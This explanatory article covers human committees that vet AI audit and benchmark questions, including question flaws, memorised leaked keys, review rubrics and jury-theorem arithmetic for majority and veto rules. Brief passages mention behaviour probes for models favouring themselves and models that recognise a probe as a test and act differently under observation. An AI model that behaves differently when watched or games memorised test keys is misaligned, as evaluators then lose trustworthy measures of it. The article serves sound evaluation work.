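# Human review committees for AI audit questions: random selection, redundancy and majority decisions

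## What is an audit question, and why does someone have to vet it?

An audit question is a question or task that someone gives to an AI system to find out what it can do or how it behaves. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers use them. A set of audit questions with a fixed way of scoring is a benchmark, and benchmark scores influence decisions about which models to release and what safeguards they need. For most of the field's history, people wrote the questions. Language models now write many of them, far faster than a staff of experts could, but some of these questions are wrong, ambiguous or unsafe. One way to catch them is a human review committee, in which several people review each question and decide by vote whether to use it.

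### The parts of an audit question

The prompt is the text, sometimes with an image, that the system receives. The reference answer, or key, is the answer the question's writer considers correct. The scoring rule turns the system's response into a mark. Tasks for agents (systems that work over many steps, running programs or editing files) need a fourth part, the environment in which the agent acts.

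A knowledge question is the simplest case. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam, includes a question about how many paired tendons a certain small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer key is a number, and a response scores if it matches.

A behaviour probe is scored against a description of the behaviour rather than an answer key. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic tool for generating such probes, tested whether models favour themselves by giving each model a decision in which it was one of the options. A second model, the judge, reads the conversation and rates how strongly the behaviour showed. A rating of 7 or more out of 10 counts as an occurrence.

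Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a task in which an agent has to repair a program that lets people log in with an empty password. The environment is the code and the tools for changing it, the reference is a repair that already passes every check, and the scoring rule includes automated tests that try to log in with an empty password. The scoring rule has to check the right thing. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the rule should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

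### Why machines write the questions

A test can no longer separate the top models once they all score close to the maximum, a problem called saturation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey of 60 widely used benchmarks in which nearly half showed signs of it. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports that average accuracy exceeded 90% on 49.7% of the items in 18 existing benchmarks. Replacing saturated questions by hand is slow and expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in its public set, drew on nearly 1,000 contributors and a prize pool of $500,000.

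Published questions also leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct test for this on four base models, models that have had only the first, general stage of training. The researchers gave each model a test question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and counted how many other questions from the same test it reproduced with their answers, none of which were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. When every leaked item was marked wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. That correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items unaided, but the other three models lost 5 points or less.

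The main reason to generate questions on demand is that a new question is not in the training data of a model trained before it was written. Bloom produces different scenarios on every run, and Anthropic reported that test suites for four behaviours took only a few days to design and generate. Petri, a sister tool in which one model audits another, has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute has also used it. Generating questions can also improve coverage, because a person who writes a hundred questions drifts towards favourite topics, whereas a program can require a model to write a set number on each topic.

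### How a model writes them

An early and simple method rephrases questions that people have already written. In *LLMAuditor*, Amirizaniani, Yao and colleagues (2024) had one model write five versions of a question and a second model answer all five. If the answers were inconsistent, something was wrong with the second model's knowledge. The first model was instructed to make each version relevant, meaning that it kept the original's intent and so had a similar correct answer, and to make the five diverse, as though different people were asking.

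In an older tool, AdaTest, a person filtered every question the model suggested. Amirizaniani and colleagues wanted to avoid that work, so they had people vet the model's instructions instead. Human raters judged 50 rephrasings in each round, and the team revised the instructions between rounds. The share of rephrasings with at least medium relevance rose from 53% to 62% and then to 78%. The team stopped there, although its threshold was 80%. After that, the model wrote questions without a person reading each one.

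The paper's own example shows that rephrasing can change a question's meaning. The original question was "Which major cities get more international arrivals than Paris?" The five versions included one about popular destinations in Europe other than Paris and one about how many tourists visit London compared with Paris. These questions have different right answers, so a perfectly consistent model would answer them differently, and an auditor who trusted the rephrasings would attribute the difference to the model.

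In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) went further and had models write whole tests. They first summarized the topics, terminology and constraints of an existing human-made test in a "domain card", which left out the questions themselves. A model then used the card to write new questions in batches, under quotas for topic, format, five levels of difficulty and the share of questions meant to mislead the system. After each batch, a program counted what was still missing and requested more questions to fill the gaps. Finally, ten models (twelve for one of the tests) answered every question, while automatic checks and a judge model flagged questions that were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key or broke the constraints.

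The models wrote 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The filters kept 14,893 and rejected about 11%. The rejection rate depended on the writer, ranging from 3.5% for the best of the six main models to 14.1% for the worst. Models that were better at answering questions tended to be better at writing them, but the correlation was only moderate (a rank correlation of about 0.37). All the writers were models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The filters were automated, and people examined only about 150 of the questions. Several of the models that answered the questions had also written some, so an error shared by the writer and the checkers could pass every filter.

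A test's content also depends on who writes its questions. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's had a Democratic slant more often than any other model's. A set of questions can lean even if no single question is faulty, so someone reading them one at a time would have trouble noticing.

### What can be wrong with a question

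The wording of an audit question can be ambiguous. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a response passes. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at the command line, did not meet this standard because the instructions didn't specify where to save a script, but the tests checked for it in one particular location.

The reference answer can be wrong. A model that writes a question usually writes the reference answer too, so its errors about the subject become errors in the grading.

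A scoring rule can reject right answers. On CORE-Bench, one grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's score on that test rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic's staff fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, so the bad scoring accounts for only part of the increase. A scoring rule can also accept wrong answers, as when τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes.

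Ambiguity, wrong answer keys and faulty scoring all make a question look difficult. *MMGist* calls such items "pseudo-hard". Of 23,250 items in existing image-and-text benchmarks, 695 were marked wrong for all twelve models tested, and human reviewers found that 27.8% of those 695 were defective.

A sound question can still be useless because it is too easy. *KLEAR* (2026), a project that generates Korean-language questions, screens for this with a weaker model. If that model answers correctly, the question goes back to its writer for one revision. A separate model checks the question against eleven other criteria, since a question can meet all of them and still be too easy.

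Other questions work as written but do not measure what their users claim. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* treats validity as a property of the interpretation people attach to a score, rather than of the test itself. A programming question no longer fairly measures programming once the model has memorised it. If a behaviour probe is so unrealistic that the model recognises it as a test, it measures how the model behaves under observation. Finally, a question can be dangerous to write down or answer, which is why Humanity's Last Exam barred content related to weapons of mass destruction.

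### The rarest noble gas on Earth

One item in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has several of these faults at once. The question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the answer in the key was oganesson.

It is easy to see the reasoning behind the answer key. Oganesson is element 118, at the bottom of the noble-gas column in the periodic table. Physicists in Russia first made a single atom of it in 2002, according to Massey University's *Oganesson* (2017). One atom is about as rare as a substance can get, and the year in the question looks like a clue.

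FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, criticised the question in detail in 2025. Chemists predict that oganesson would be a solid rather than a gas, and reactive enough that some dispute whether it is noble. Nobody could settle this by experiment, because laboratories had reported only five atoms of it by 2020, as Scientific American noted. Published tallies of the noble gases in terrestrial matter leave it out. Its atoms also decay within about a thousandth of a second, so the Earth contained none for practically all of 2002. A chemist who answered "radon", the rarest naturally occurring noble gas, would have a good defence but would be marked wrong.

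A question like this gets past reviewers with graduate degrees because it meets the formal requirements. It looks precise, has a one-word answer that a grader can check instantly, and comes with a written rationale. A reviewer who glances at the periodic table and looks up the date of discovery finds that both fit. Finding the objections takes a search through the geochemistry literature, and the exam's instructions, as FutureHouse quoted them, did not require reviewers to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes.

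The exam's difficulty filter increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Before human review, several leading models tried each question, and the organisers rejected it if the models matched the key. This removes easy questions but lets through nearly every question with a wrong key, because a correct answer won't match it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter passes 190 sound questions and close to 50 bad ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% of submissions to about 21% of the questions reviewers see.

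### What bad questions do to a score

Take a test of 1,000 questions of which 10% have wrong keys. A perfect model gives the true answer every time, collects 900 marks and loses the other 100. Its score is 90%. More generally, if *e* is the share of wrong keys, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound questions and *m* the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match, then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

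Errors in the answer key can change the ranking because *m* varies between models, and they would matter little if every model lost the same 10 points. A model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly but shares half of the question-writer's mistakes scores 855 + 50 = 905 marks, or 90.5%, which beats the perfect model's 90%. This is a real possibility when the tested model and the writing model learned from similar data. A model that has memorised the leaked key scores 100% because it also repeats the key's errors.

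Bad questions also matter more as models improve. On a test with 900 sound questions and 100 with wrong answer keys, a model that gets 98% of the sound questions right and matches none of the wrong keys fails 18 sound questions and 100 bad ones. About 85% of its apparent failures then come from errors in the test, so a developer who examines them for the model's weaknesses will mostly be studying typing errors and incorrect chemistry.

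In behaviour tests, badly built probes can make a model look better behaved than it is. If a tenth of the probes could never bring out the behaviour, a model that misbehaves in 20% of fair trials will show a rate of 18%.

Filtering out the broken questions may not fully repair a test. In BenchBench, models that wrote more broken questions also tended to write remaining questions that were worse at telling strong models from weak ones (a correlation of about −0.62). This fits the suspicion that some "hard" tests are hard because they are muddled, though six question-writing models is a small sample.

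### The committee scheme

In the committee scheme, people review each question before it is used. An organiser first assembles a pool of everyone qualified and available to review questions, then randomly draws a few members, say three, to form a panel for each question. Each panel member reads the prompt, the key and the scoring rule without conferring with the others, and votes to accept or reject the question. Having several people judge the same question independently is called redundancy. Using three reviewers triples the labour, but one may catch what another misses. Under majority rule, the question is used if more than half of its panel accepts it, so two votes out of three are enough, whereas under a veto rule a single rejection keeps it out.

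A panel can make two kinds of error. Approving the oganesson question would be a false accept, which lets a flawed or unsafe question into the test. Rejecting the hummingbird question because nobody on the panel knows the anatomy and the wording looks odd would be a false reject, which keeps a sound question out. With the same reviewers, a veto rule gives fewer false accepts and more false rejects than majority rule.

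## How does a question pass through a review committee?

Most of the steps below come from exam boards, which reviewed questions by committee long before anyone tested a language model. The boards usually have separate people check content and fairness. Content reviewers ask whether the answer is right, whether the wording is clear and whether the topic belongs in the test. Fairness reviewers look for anything that would trip up or upset some test-takers for reasons unrelated to the subject.

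Smarter Balanced, a group of US states that share school tests, brought teachers from eight states to Chicago for a week to do both jobs on its mathematics and English questions. ETS, which makes the TOEFL and GRE exams, checks its questions for offensive material, stereotypes and bias, and trains every employee who writes or reviews them. Its *Guidelines for Developing Fair Tests and Communications* (ETS, 2022) has a chapter on the groups of people that reviewers should consider.

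The National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees the US national school assessment, reviews every question before any student sees it, even in a pilot. After the pilot, staff revise the questions based on students' answers and put the set through the same review again, according to NCES, the federal education statistics agency that runs the assessment.

### From candidate to panel

For *LG-Bench*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 13,250 life-science questions from recent journal articles. One concerns an experiment in which donor cells pass mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, to cancer cells. When the experimenters raised the ratio of donors to recipients from 1:10 to 1:1, more of the cancer cells received mitochondria. The question is what the chance of a transfer mainly depends on. The answer marked correct is the abundance of donor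 cells, which creates more opportunities for contact. The other options are the recipient's stage in the cell cycle, the rate at which its mitochondria divide, and the glucose in the serum. Suppose that this question, which passed LG-Bench's own checks, now comes before a committee.

Programs and language models first remove candidates that nobody needs to read. *The interactive reading task* (Attali, Runge and colleagues, 2022) describes such filtering for the machine-written reading passages in the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use for admissions. The filters removed passages that were too long or too short, repeated a run of eight words, contained terms from a list of offensive words or included a sentence to which a language model gave a very low probability.

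Models can also screen questions by trying to answer them. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can follow citations from one computer-science paper to others. Three models first attempted each question with only the starting paper, and the team dropped 68 questions that they could answer without a search. The models then received the papers that contain the answer. If they still did not converge on the key, the team treated the key as weak and dropped the question, which removed another 434 of the original 1,651. This second filter is the reverse of the difficulty filter on Humanity's Last Exam, which kept the questions that models got wrong. *AgentHop*'s filter catches wrong keys, but it must also discard some sound questions that are too hard for the models.

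An organiser who skips the filters will pay specialists to find missing files. Even after filtering, 12 of the 35 questions that AgentHop's human audit removed relied on a source paper whose text had not loaded properly. The mitochondria question would probably pass every filter described here, except perhaps one that checks whether a question's wording gives away its answer.

The organiser then assigns the question to a panel, drawing its members at random so that nobody can choose who judges it. If reviewers choose which questions to judge, the obscure ones may never reach anyone qualified to judge them. Whoever wrote or commissioned the question stays off the panel. *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS in medical education* recommends two to four experts, including people who know the subject and people who know how to write questions. A cell biologist can check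 whether the mitochondria question describes the experiment correctly. A question-writing specialist may notice that only one of the four options mentions the one thing the experimenters changed, so a reader who knows no biology could pick the right answer.

### Judging alone

Each reviewer then judges the question without seeing the others' verdicts. Suppose two reviewers each overlook a certain flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both overlook it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and always goes along with it, the figure stays at 30%, because the second review adds nothing. Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere in between. Copying is hard to detect because copied verdicts agree with each other, which makes the panel's records look better than those of reviewers who judged independently.

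In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI helpers. The helpers raised the share of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%, but people often accepted a helper's assessment of a failure, and its draft report, with little change. People might give a colleague's assessment more or less weight than an AI's, so this evidence about human review committees is indirect.

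Notes from a model pose the same risk. AgentHop's auditors used a guide in which GPT-5.4, which had also written the questions, broke each answer into claims and checked them against the sources. This sped up the work, but an auditor who starts from such a list may overlook what is missing from it. LG-Bench's experts likewise had the written reasons of three models that had already voted. The experts agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though some of that agreement may come from reading the same notes.

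The reviewing software can easily prevent colleagues from copying each other by hiding all verdicts until the last one is in. If the reviewers later discuss the question and change their minds, the software keeps their original verdicts on file.

### A rubric with severity levels

A rubric is a written list of what to check and how much each fault matters. Without one, reviewers apply their own standards, and even shared guidelines leave much to their judgment. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* (Runge, Attali and colleagues, 2024) describes ten reviewers who edited machine-written conversations for Duolingo's test. The share of material each reviewer changed ranged from about 25% to 48%.

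For multiple-choice questions, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, took a list of 19 rules from education research and applied it to AI benchmarks. A question should have one right answer, for instance, and believable wrong ones, and its grammar should not give the answer away. Agent tasks and behaviour probes need broader checks. A reviewer of a mixed set could work through these in order:

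1. Answer the question before looking at the key. Do the two agree?
2. Could a competent person defend a different answer?
3. Does a source other than the writer's own rationale support the key?
4. Would the scoring rule accept every correct response, and refuse an empty or wrong one?
5. Could someone succeed without the knowledge or skill that the question is for?
6. Is the point worth testing, and does it belong in this test?
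7. Could the question, or a good answer to it, help someone do harm?

The order matters for the first check, because the answer key to the oganesson question looks plausible to anyone who reads it before thinking about noble gases. The sixth check is easy to forget. Of the 397 questions that LG-Bench's experts rejected, 214 focused on barely relevant details, 136 were on topics unsuitable for a test, and only 47 contained a factual or logical error.

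The reviewer then grades the worst fault. The levels here are an illustration and do not come from an exam board:

| Severity | When it applies | Example | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The question or its answer could cause harm | Working steps for making a toxin | Reject, stop circulating it and alert whoever handles safety |
| Major | A correct response could lose the mark, or a response without the skill could gain it | Wrong key; two defensible answers; wording that gives the answer away | Reject in its present form |
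| Minor | The fault does not affect which responses are right | Spelling mistake; numerical options out of order | Accept, with a correction |
| None | The reviewer finds no fault | | Accept |

Without severity levels, one panel member can use "reject" for a misplaced comma and another for a wrong answer. A reviewer who notices that the mitochondria question gives away its answer marks the problem as major and writes down why.

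### Training and admission

New reviewers practise using the rubric on questions whose faults the organiser already knows. AgentHop's auditors had a 30-minute in-person session with worked examples of questions to pass, flag and remove. In *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality*, Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues (2024) write that people who review machine-written material for Duolingo have to watch for faults that human writers rarely commit, such as fluent but invented facts. BenchMarker provides a definition for each of its 19 rules, along with three questions that break the rule and three that follow it. A trainer could use the same format.

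Reviewers take a qualifying test after training, because training does not guarantee that they can do the job. Balepur and colleagues decided against using crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, because earlier research had found that crowdworkers disagreed with experts about question quality 25% of the time. A suitable test might mix 20 sound questions with 20 flawed ones, after senior reviewers have decided the correct verdict on each. The test needs separate scores for sound and flawed questions, because a candidate who accepts everything would catch no flaws but still score 50% overall, or 90% if only a tenth of the questions were flawed.

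Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20 on each kind, and call the share of flaws that a candidate catches in the long run *p*. The chance of catching exactly *k* of the 20 flawed questions is

C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 20. Adding this up for *k* from 16 to 20 gives the chance of passing that half. It is about 96% for a candidate who catches 90% of flaws, but still about 24% for one who catches only 70%. A longer test would separate the two better, at the price of more questions to prepare and more of each candidate's time. With no test at all, someone who approves everything gets a vote on every panel they join.

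### Counting votes, settling disputes, making repairs

Suppose two members of the panel accept the mitochondria question and the third reports the giveaway. The question passes under majority rule but fails under a veto rule. The organiser can also send it to adjudication, in which a senior reviewer from outside the panel reads the written reasons, checks whether the reported fault is real and makes a further decision. Two reviewers not noticing a giveaway is weak evidence that there isn't one, and counting votes alone would ignore the third reviewer's explanation.

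An outsider would be a safer judge of flagged questions than a paper's lead author, who has a stake in keeping them. AgentHop's auditors flagged 116 of 1,078 questions, and the paper's lead author kept 81 of those. Some of the flags may have meant little, since auditors had to flag any question that took them more than three minutes.

A question with a major fault can still be repaired. The writer could add another option that involves the donor cells, so that choosing between them takes some knowledge of biology. The new version then needs another review, because repairs can introduce new faults. For example, a language model wrote extra options, meant to be wrong, for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test. Balepur and colleagues found that some of these options were implausible and others were correct, which left some questions with more than one right answer.

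Editing a question can also change its difficulty. Among the ten reviewers of Duolingo's conversations, those who edited more tended to produce easier questions (a correlation of 0.71), perhaps because they removed what made the questions tricky. A second team of four experts checked all the edits, and reviewers abandoned any task that would have taken more than 20 minutes to fix.

### After acceptance

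When an accepted question goes into use, the organiser keeps its votes, reasons and version number on file, because some faults show up only when people or models try to answer. Duolingo tried out 5,246 reading items that had passed human review, and about 6% of them hardly distinguished strong test-takers from weak ones. About 3% of the wrong options were chosen by people with higher average scores than those who chose the answer marked correct, which suggests that the option was defensible or that the marked answer was hard to defend. Removing those options brought the 6% down to 2%.

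Duolingo also looks for questions on which people of similar ability but different backgrounds perform differently, and sends them back for another fairness review, according to Burstein and colleagues. It uses the reviewers' findings to update the instructions for the model that writes the questions, as well as the automatic filters. If an organiser skips this update, the next batch will have the same faults.

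The counterpart for an AI test is to read what the models did when they failed. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with hard agent tasks from existing benchmarks. In four tasks from one benchmark, the environment never triggered the events that the scoring program needed, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. A programming task required exact log messages that its instructions never specified. A reviewer who read only the prompt and the reference solution could easily miss both faults.

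### How much checking do recent tests get?

Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control. Among tests with quality control, the amount of human attention per question varies greatly.

LG-Bench relied mostly on models to review its questions. A committee of three (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3) removed 2,653 candidate questions, which left 10,597. Four experts with doctorates then checked 4,153 of these, including questions the models had flagged and a random sample of the rest, and removed 397. Sun and colleagues describe the final set of 10,200 as expert-reviewed, although no expert checked 6,444 of those questions. They combine rejections from the flagged questions and the random sample into one count, so readers cannot use the sample to estimate how many faults remain in the unchecked part.

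Harbor-Index, by contrast, put a lot of work into a few tasks. Shi and colleagues started from 6,627 tasks, kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of their attempts, and had another model cut these to 307. Fourteen human reviewers then checked the remaining tasks, each of which needed a verdict from at least one senior reviewer or two junior ones. More than 110 tasks passed, and a panel of three seniors chose 100 of them for difficulty, variety and insight. At least two seniors then studied each of the 100, repaired what they could, and dropped tasks that stayed broken or became too easy, leaving 82. Roughly a third of the hardest candidates turned out to be broken.

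AgentHop assigned each question to a single auditor. All seven auditors were graduate students in the research group that built the test, and they spent a median of 88 seconds per question. Park, Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that, without a second reading, they could not measure how often two auditors would have agreed.

AI-written exam questions provide more points of comparison. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, specialists kept 41.5% of 260 questions as they were, edited 33.1% and discarded the rest. The discard rate reached 41.7% in clinical microbiology. In *Generation of Kazakhstan's unified national testing variants using AI*, experts rejected only 2.5% of 200 questions but corrected 47%.

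| Test | Candidates that people reviewed | Kept, including repaired ones |
|---|---|---|
| LG-Bench | 4,153 | 3,756 (90%) |
| Harbor-Index | 307 | 82 (27%) |
| AgentHop | 1,078 | 1,043 (97%) |
| Duolingo reading passages | 789 | 454 (58%) |
| Duolingo listening tasks | 900 | 713 (79%) |
| Pathology questions | 260 | 194 (75%) |
| Kazakhstan's national test | 200 | 195 (97.5%) |

These shares are hard to compare. Harbor-Index began with tasks that models had failed, which are more likely to be broken, and its organisers also dropped sound tasks to keep the set small. Duolingo's reading team discarded any passage that needed more than a few minor edits, while the listening team was willing to spend up to 20 minutes on repairs, which alone would raise the share kept. A high share also does not show that the questions were good. AgentHop's 97% could mean that the filters had already removed most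 of the bad questions, or that the auditors read too quickly to notice them.

Each reading passage had at least three content reviews and two fairness reviews, which together took about 15 minutes of human time. Each listening task had several questions, passed through six or seven people and took about an hour. At that rate, 1,000 listening tasks would take one person roughly half a year.

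## How many reviewers does a reliable majority need?

Every extra reviewer raises the cost, so an organiser needs to know how much reliability each one adds. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785 in a work on majority decisions in general. It applies to any vote between two options of which one is correct.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

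A panel votes on whether a question is sound or flawed. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each member has the same probability *p* of voting correctly, with *p* greater than one half, and that the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the panel grows and approaches 100%.

If the panel has *n* members, an odd number so that there are no ties, the majority is right when at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them are. The chance that exactly *k* members are right is

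C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

and adding this up for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* gives the reliability of the majority. For three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The total is 89.6%. The table applies the same formula to other panels.

| Accuracy of each reviewer | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
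|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. In a few tosses, the wrong side can easily come up more often. In a very large number of tosses, the share of correct ones settles close to *p*, which is above one half, so the correct side wins.

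Two extra reviewers can change a panel's verdict only if it was decided by one vote and both of them side with the minority. When a panel of three reviewers, each 80% accurate, grows to five, the new reviewers correct a wrong majority in 6.1% of cases (one of the first three was right, and both new reviewers are). They overturn a right majority in 1.5% of cases. The difference of 4.6 percentage points raises the panel's accuracy from 89.6% to 94.2%.

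Each further pair of reviewers adds less. On 1,000 questions, going from one reviewer to three requires 2,000 extra reviews and prevents 96 wrong decisions, about one for every 21 extra reviews. Going from five to seven requires another 2,000 reviews and prevents about 25, or one for every 81. Using more accurate reviewers often helps more than adding reviewers. A single reviewer with 90% accuracy does slightly better than a majority vote of three with 80% accuracy, and it would take nearly 40 reviewers with 60% accuracy to match those three.

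The theorem works in reverse when each reviewer is right less than 50% of the time, so adding reviewers makes a correct majority less likely. Three reviewers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and seven produce one 29% of the time. A reviewer who is good overall can easily be below 50% on one particular kind of question.

### False accepts and false rejects

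A single accuracy figure does not distinguish accepting a flawed question from rejecting a sound one. For example, three reviewers might each check the same 1,000 questions, 100 of which are flawed. Each reviewer catches 70% of the flawed questions and passes 90% of the sound ones, and their errors are independent.

Under majority rule, the panel accepts a flawed question if at least two of the three reviewers overlook the flaw. The chance of this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%, so the panel accepts about 22 of the 100 flawed questions. It rejects a sound question if at least two reviewers reject it. The chance of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, so the panel discards about 25 of the 900 sound questions.

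Under a veto rule, a flawed question gets through only if all three reviewers overlook the flaw. The chance of that is 0.3³ = 2.7%, so about 3 flawed questions get through. A sound question now needs all three reviewers to accept it. The chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, so the panel discards about 244 sound questions.

| Panel and rule | Flawed questions let through | Sound questions discarded | Flawed share of the final test |
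|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 90 | 3.6% |
| Three, majority | 22 | 25 | 2.4% |
| Three, veto | 3 | 244 | 0.4% |
| Five, majority | 16 | 8 | 1.8% |
| Five, two rejections are enough | 3 | 73 | 0.4% |

With these reviewers, a majority of three mostly protects sound questions, cutting false rejects from 90 to 25 but false accepts only from 30 to 22. Organisers could more often use the compromise in the last row, a panel of five that discards any question with two or more rejections. It accepts about as few flawed questions as a three-person veto and discards less than a third as many sound ones.

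The choice between majority and veto depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Changing a three-person panel from majority to veto keeps out 19 more flawed questions but loses 219 more sound ones. The change is worthwhile if including a flawed question does more than about twelve times as much harm as losing a sound one. That may well be the case even for ordinary knowledge questions when a model can write a replacement for a few cents. If each question is an agent task that took days to build, majority rule is probably better.

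The figure of twelve also depends on how common flaws are. If a third of the questions were broken, as was the case among the hardest candidates for Harbor-Index, the figure would fall to about two and a half, because a single reviewer's rejection would be much more likely to be right. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to reject any sound question. If they tend to reject sound questions on subjects they don't know, the 244 discarded ones will include a large share of the obscure topics, and the test will cover a narrower range of subjects as well as being shorter.

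A majority vote can miss most flaws even when each reviewer's overall accuracy is high. A reviewer who catches 45% of flaws and passes 95% of sound questions is right on 900 of the 1,000 questions. But a majority of three such reviewers catches only 42.5% of flaws, and a majority of five catches 40.7%. The theorem holds for both kinds of question only if reviewers are right more than half the time on each. Overall accuracy mostly reflects performance on sound questions, because there are many more of them.

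A veto rule has its own weakness because it may discourage thoughtful reviewers from rejecting questions. With the original rates, a reviewer makes 70 correct rejections and 90 mistaken ones, so a question that looks flawed to them really is flawed about 44% of the time. But their veto changes the outcome only if both colleagues accept the question, and in that case the chance of a real flaw is just 8%. A reviewer who works this out might accept the question anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reasoning in a nine-member jury and gives reasons to doubt that many people vote this way, one being that people often just want to give their honest opinion. An organiser can help by asking reviewers to report what they see and using the voting rule to combine their answers.

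### When reviewers make the same mistake

All these figures assume independent errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who study the theorem as an argument for democracy, call this premise "notoriously violated". Hiding the votes stops reviewers from copying each other, but other common influences can still lead them to the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. Reviewers who learned chemistry from similar textbooks could each conclude, without consulting each other, that oganesson is a noble gas.

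A simple model shows how much this can cost. On 30% of questions, something leads all reviewers to the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time. On the other 70% they judge independently, again with 80% accuracy. Five reviewers then produce a correct majority in

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 94.2% = 89.9%

of cases. Five partly dependent reviewers are thus about as good as three independent ones. An unlimited number would get every question right in the independent 70% but still only 80% of the rest, which makes 94%. An organiser who wants 95% can't get there by hiring more of the same people. Bringing in reviewers who were trained differently could help, if it reduces the 30%.

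*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991), an early work on correlated voting, describes dependence by how strongly each pair of votes is correlated. In the model above, the correlation between any two reviewers' correctness is 0.3. This correlation alone does not determine whether a larger panel will be more accurate. Extra reviewers always help a little in this model, but Kaniovski (2008) proved that in another model of positively correlated votes, enlarging a jury can make it worse up to a certain size, after which it improves.

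Another classic model has an opinion leader, whose verdict each other member copies with some probability. Suppose every member, including the leader, is right 80% of the time when judging alone. If the leader is wrong and the others copy 40% of the time, each of them is right with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Because this is below one half, a very large panel will nearly always be wrong when its leader is, and its accuracy will be about 80%. Smaller panels do somewhat better because the other members sometimes outvote a mistaken leader by chance. A panel of five that includes the leader is right about 85% of the time. The copying rate must be below 37.5% for a large panel to reliably overrule a mistaken leader. A machine-written note that every reviewer reads before voting could have the same effect as a leader, as could a colluder's instructions to the rest of a panel.

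### Easy questions and misleading ones

Some questions are easy to judge and others are misleading. If reviewers are right 90% of the time on four fifths of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 80%. A majority of five is then right on 99.1% of the easy questions but only 31.7% of the misleading ones, or 85.7% overall. If reviewers were 80% accurate on every question, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time.

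Larger panels are no more accurate. As the panel grows, it gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy falls back towards 80%. The table compares the three cases, and an individual reviewer is right 80% of the time in all of them.

| Panel size | Independent errors | Shared verdict on 30% of questions | One fifth of questions misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
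| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.7% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.9% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 93.2% | 84.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 94% | 80% |

In the last column, the best panel has five members, and a panel of seven would cost 40% more for a slightly worse result. The best size depends on the numbers chosen, but the accuracy of very large panels follows a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it loosely as the group being only "as good as the facts". The majority of a very large panel is right on the cases where the evidence points the right way, and on half of those where it points neither way.

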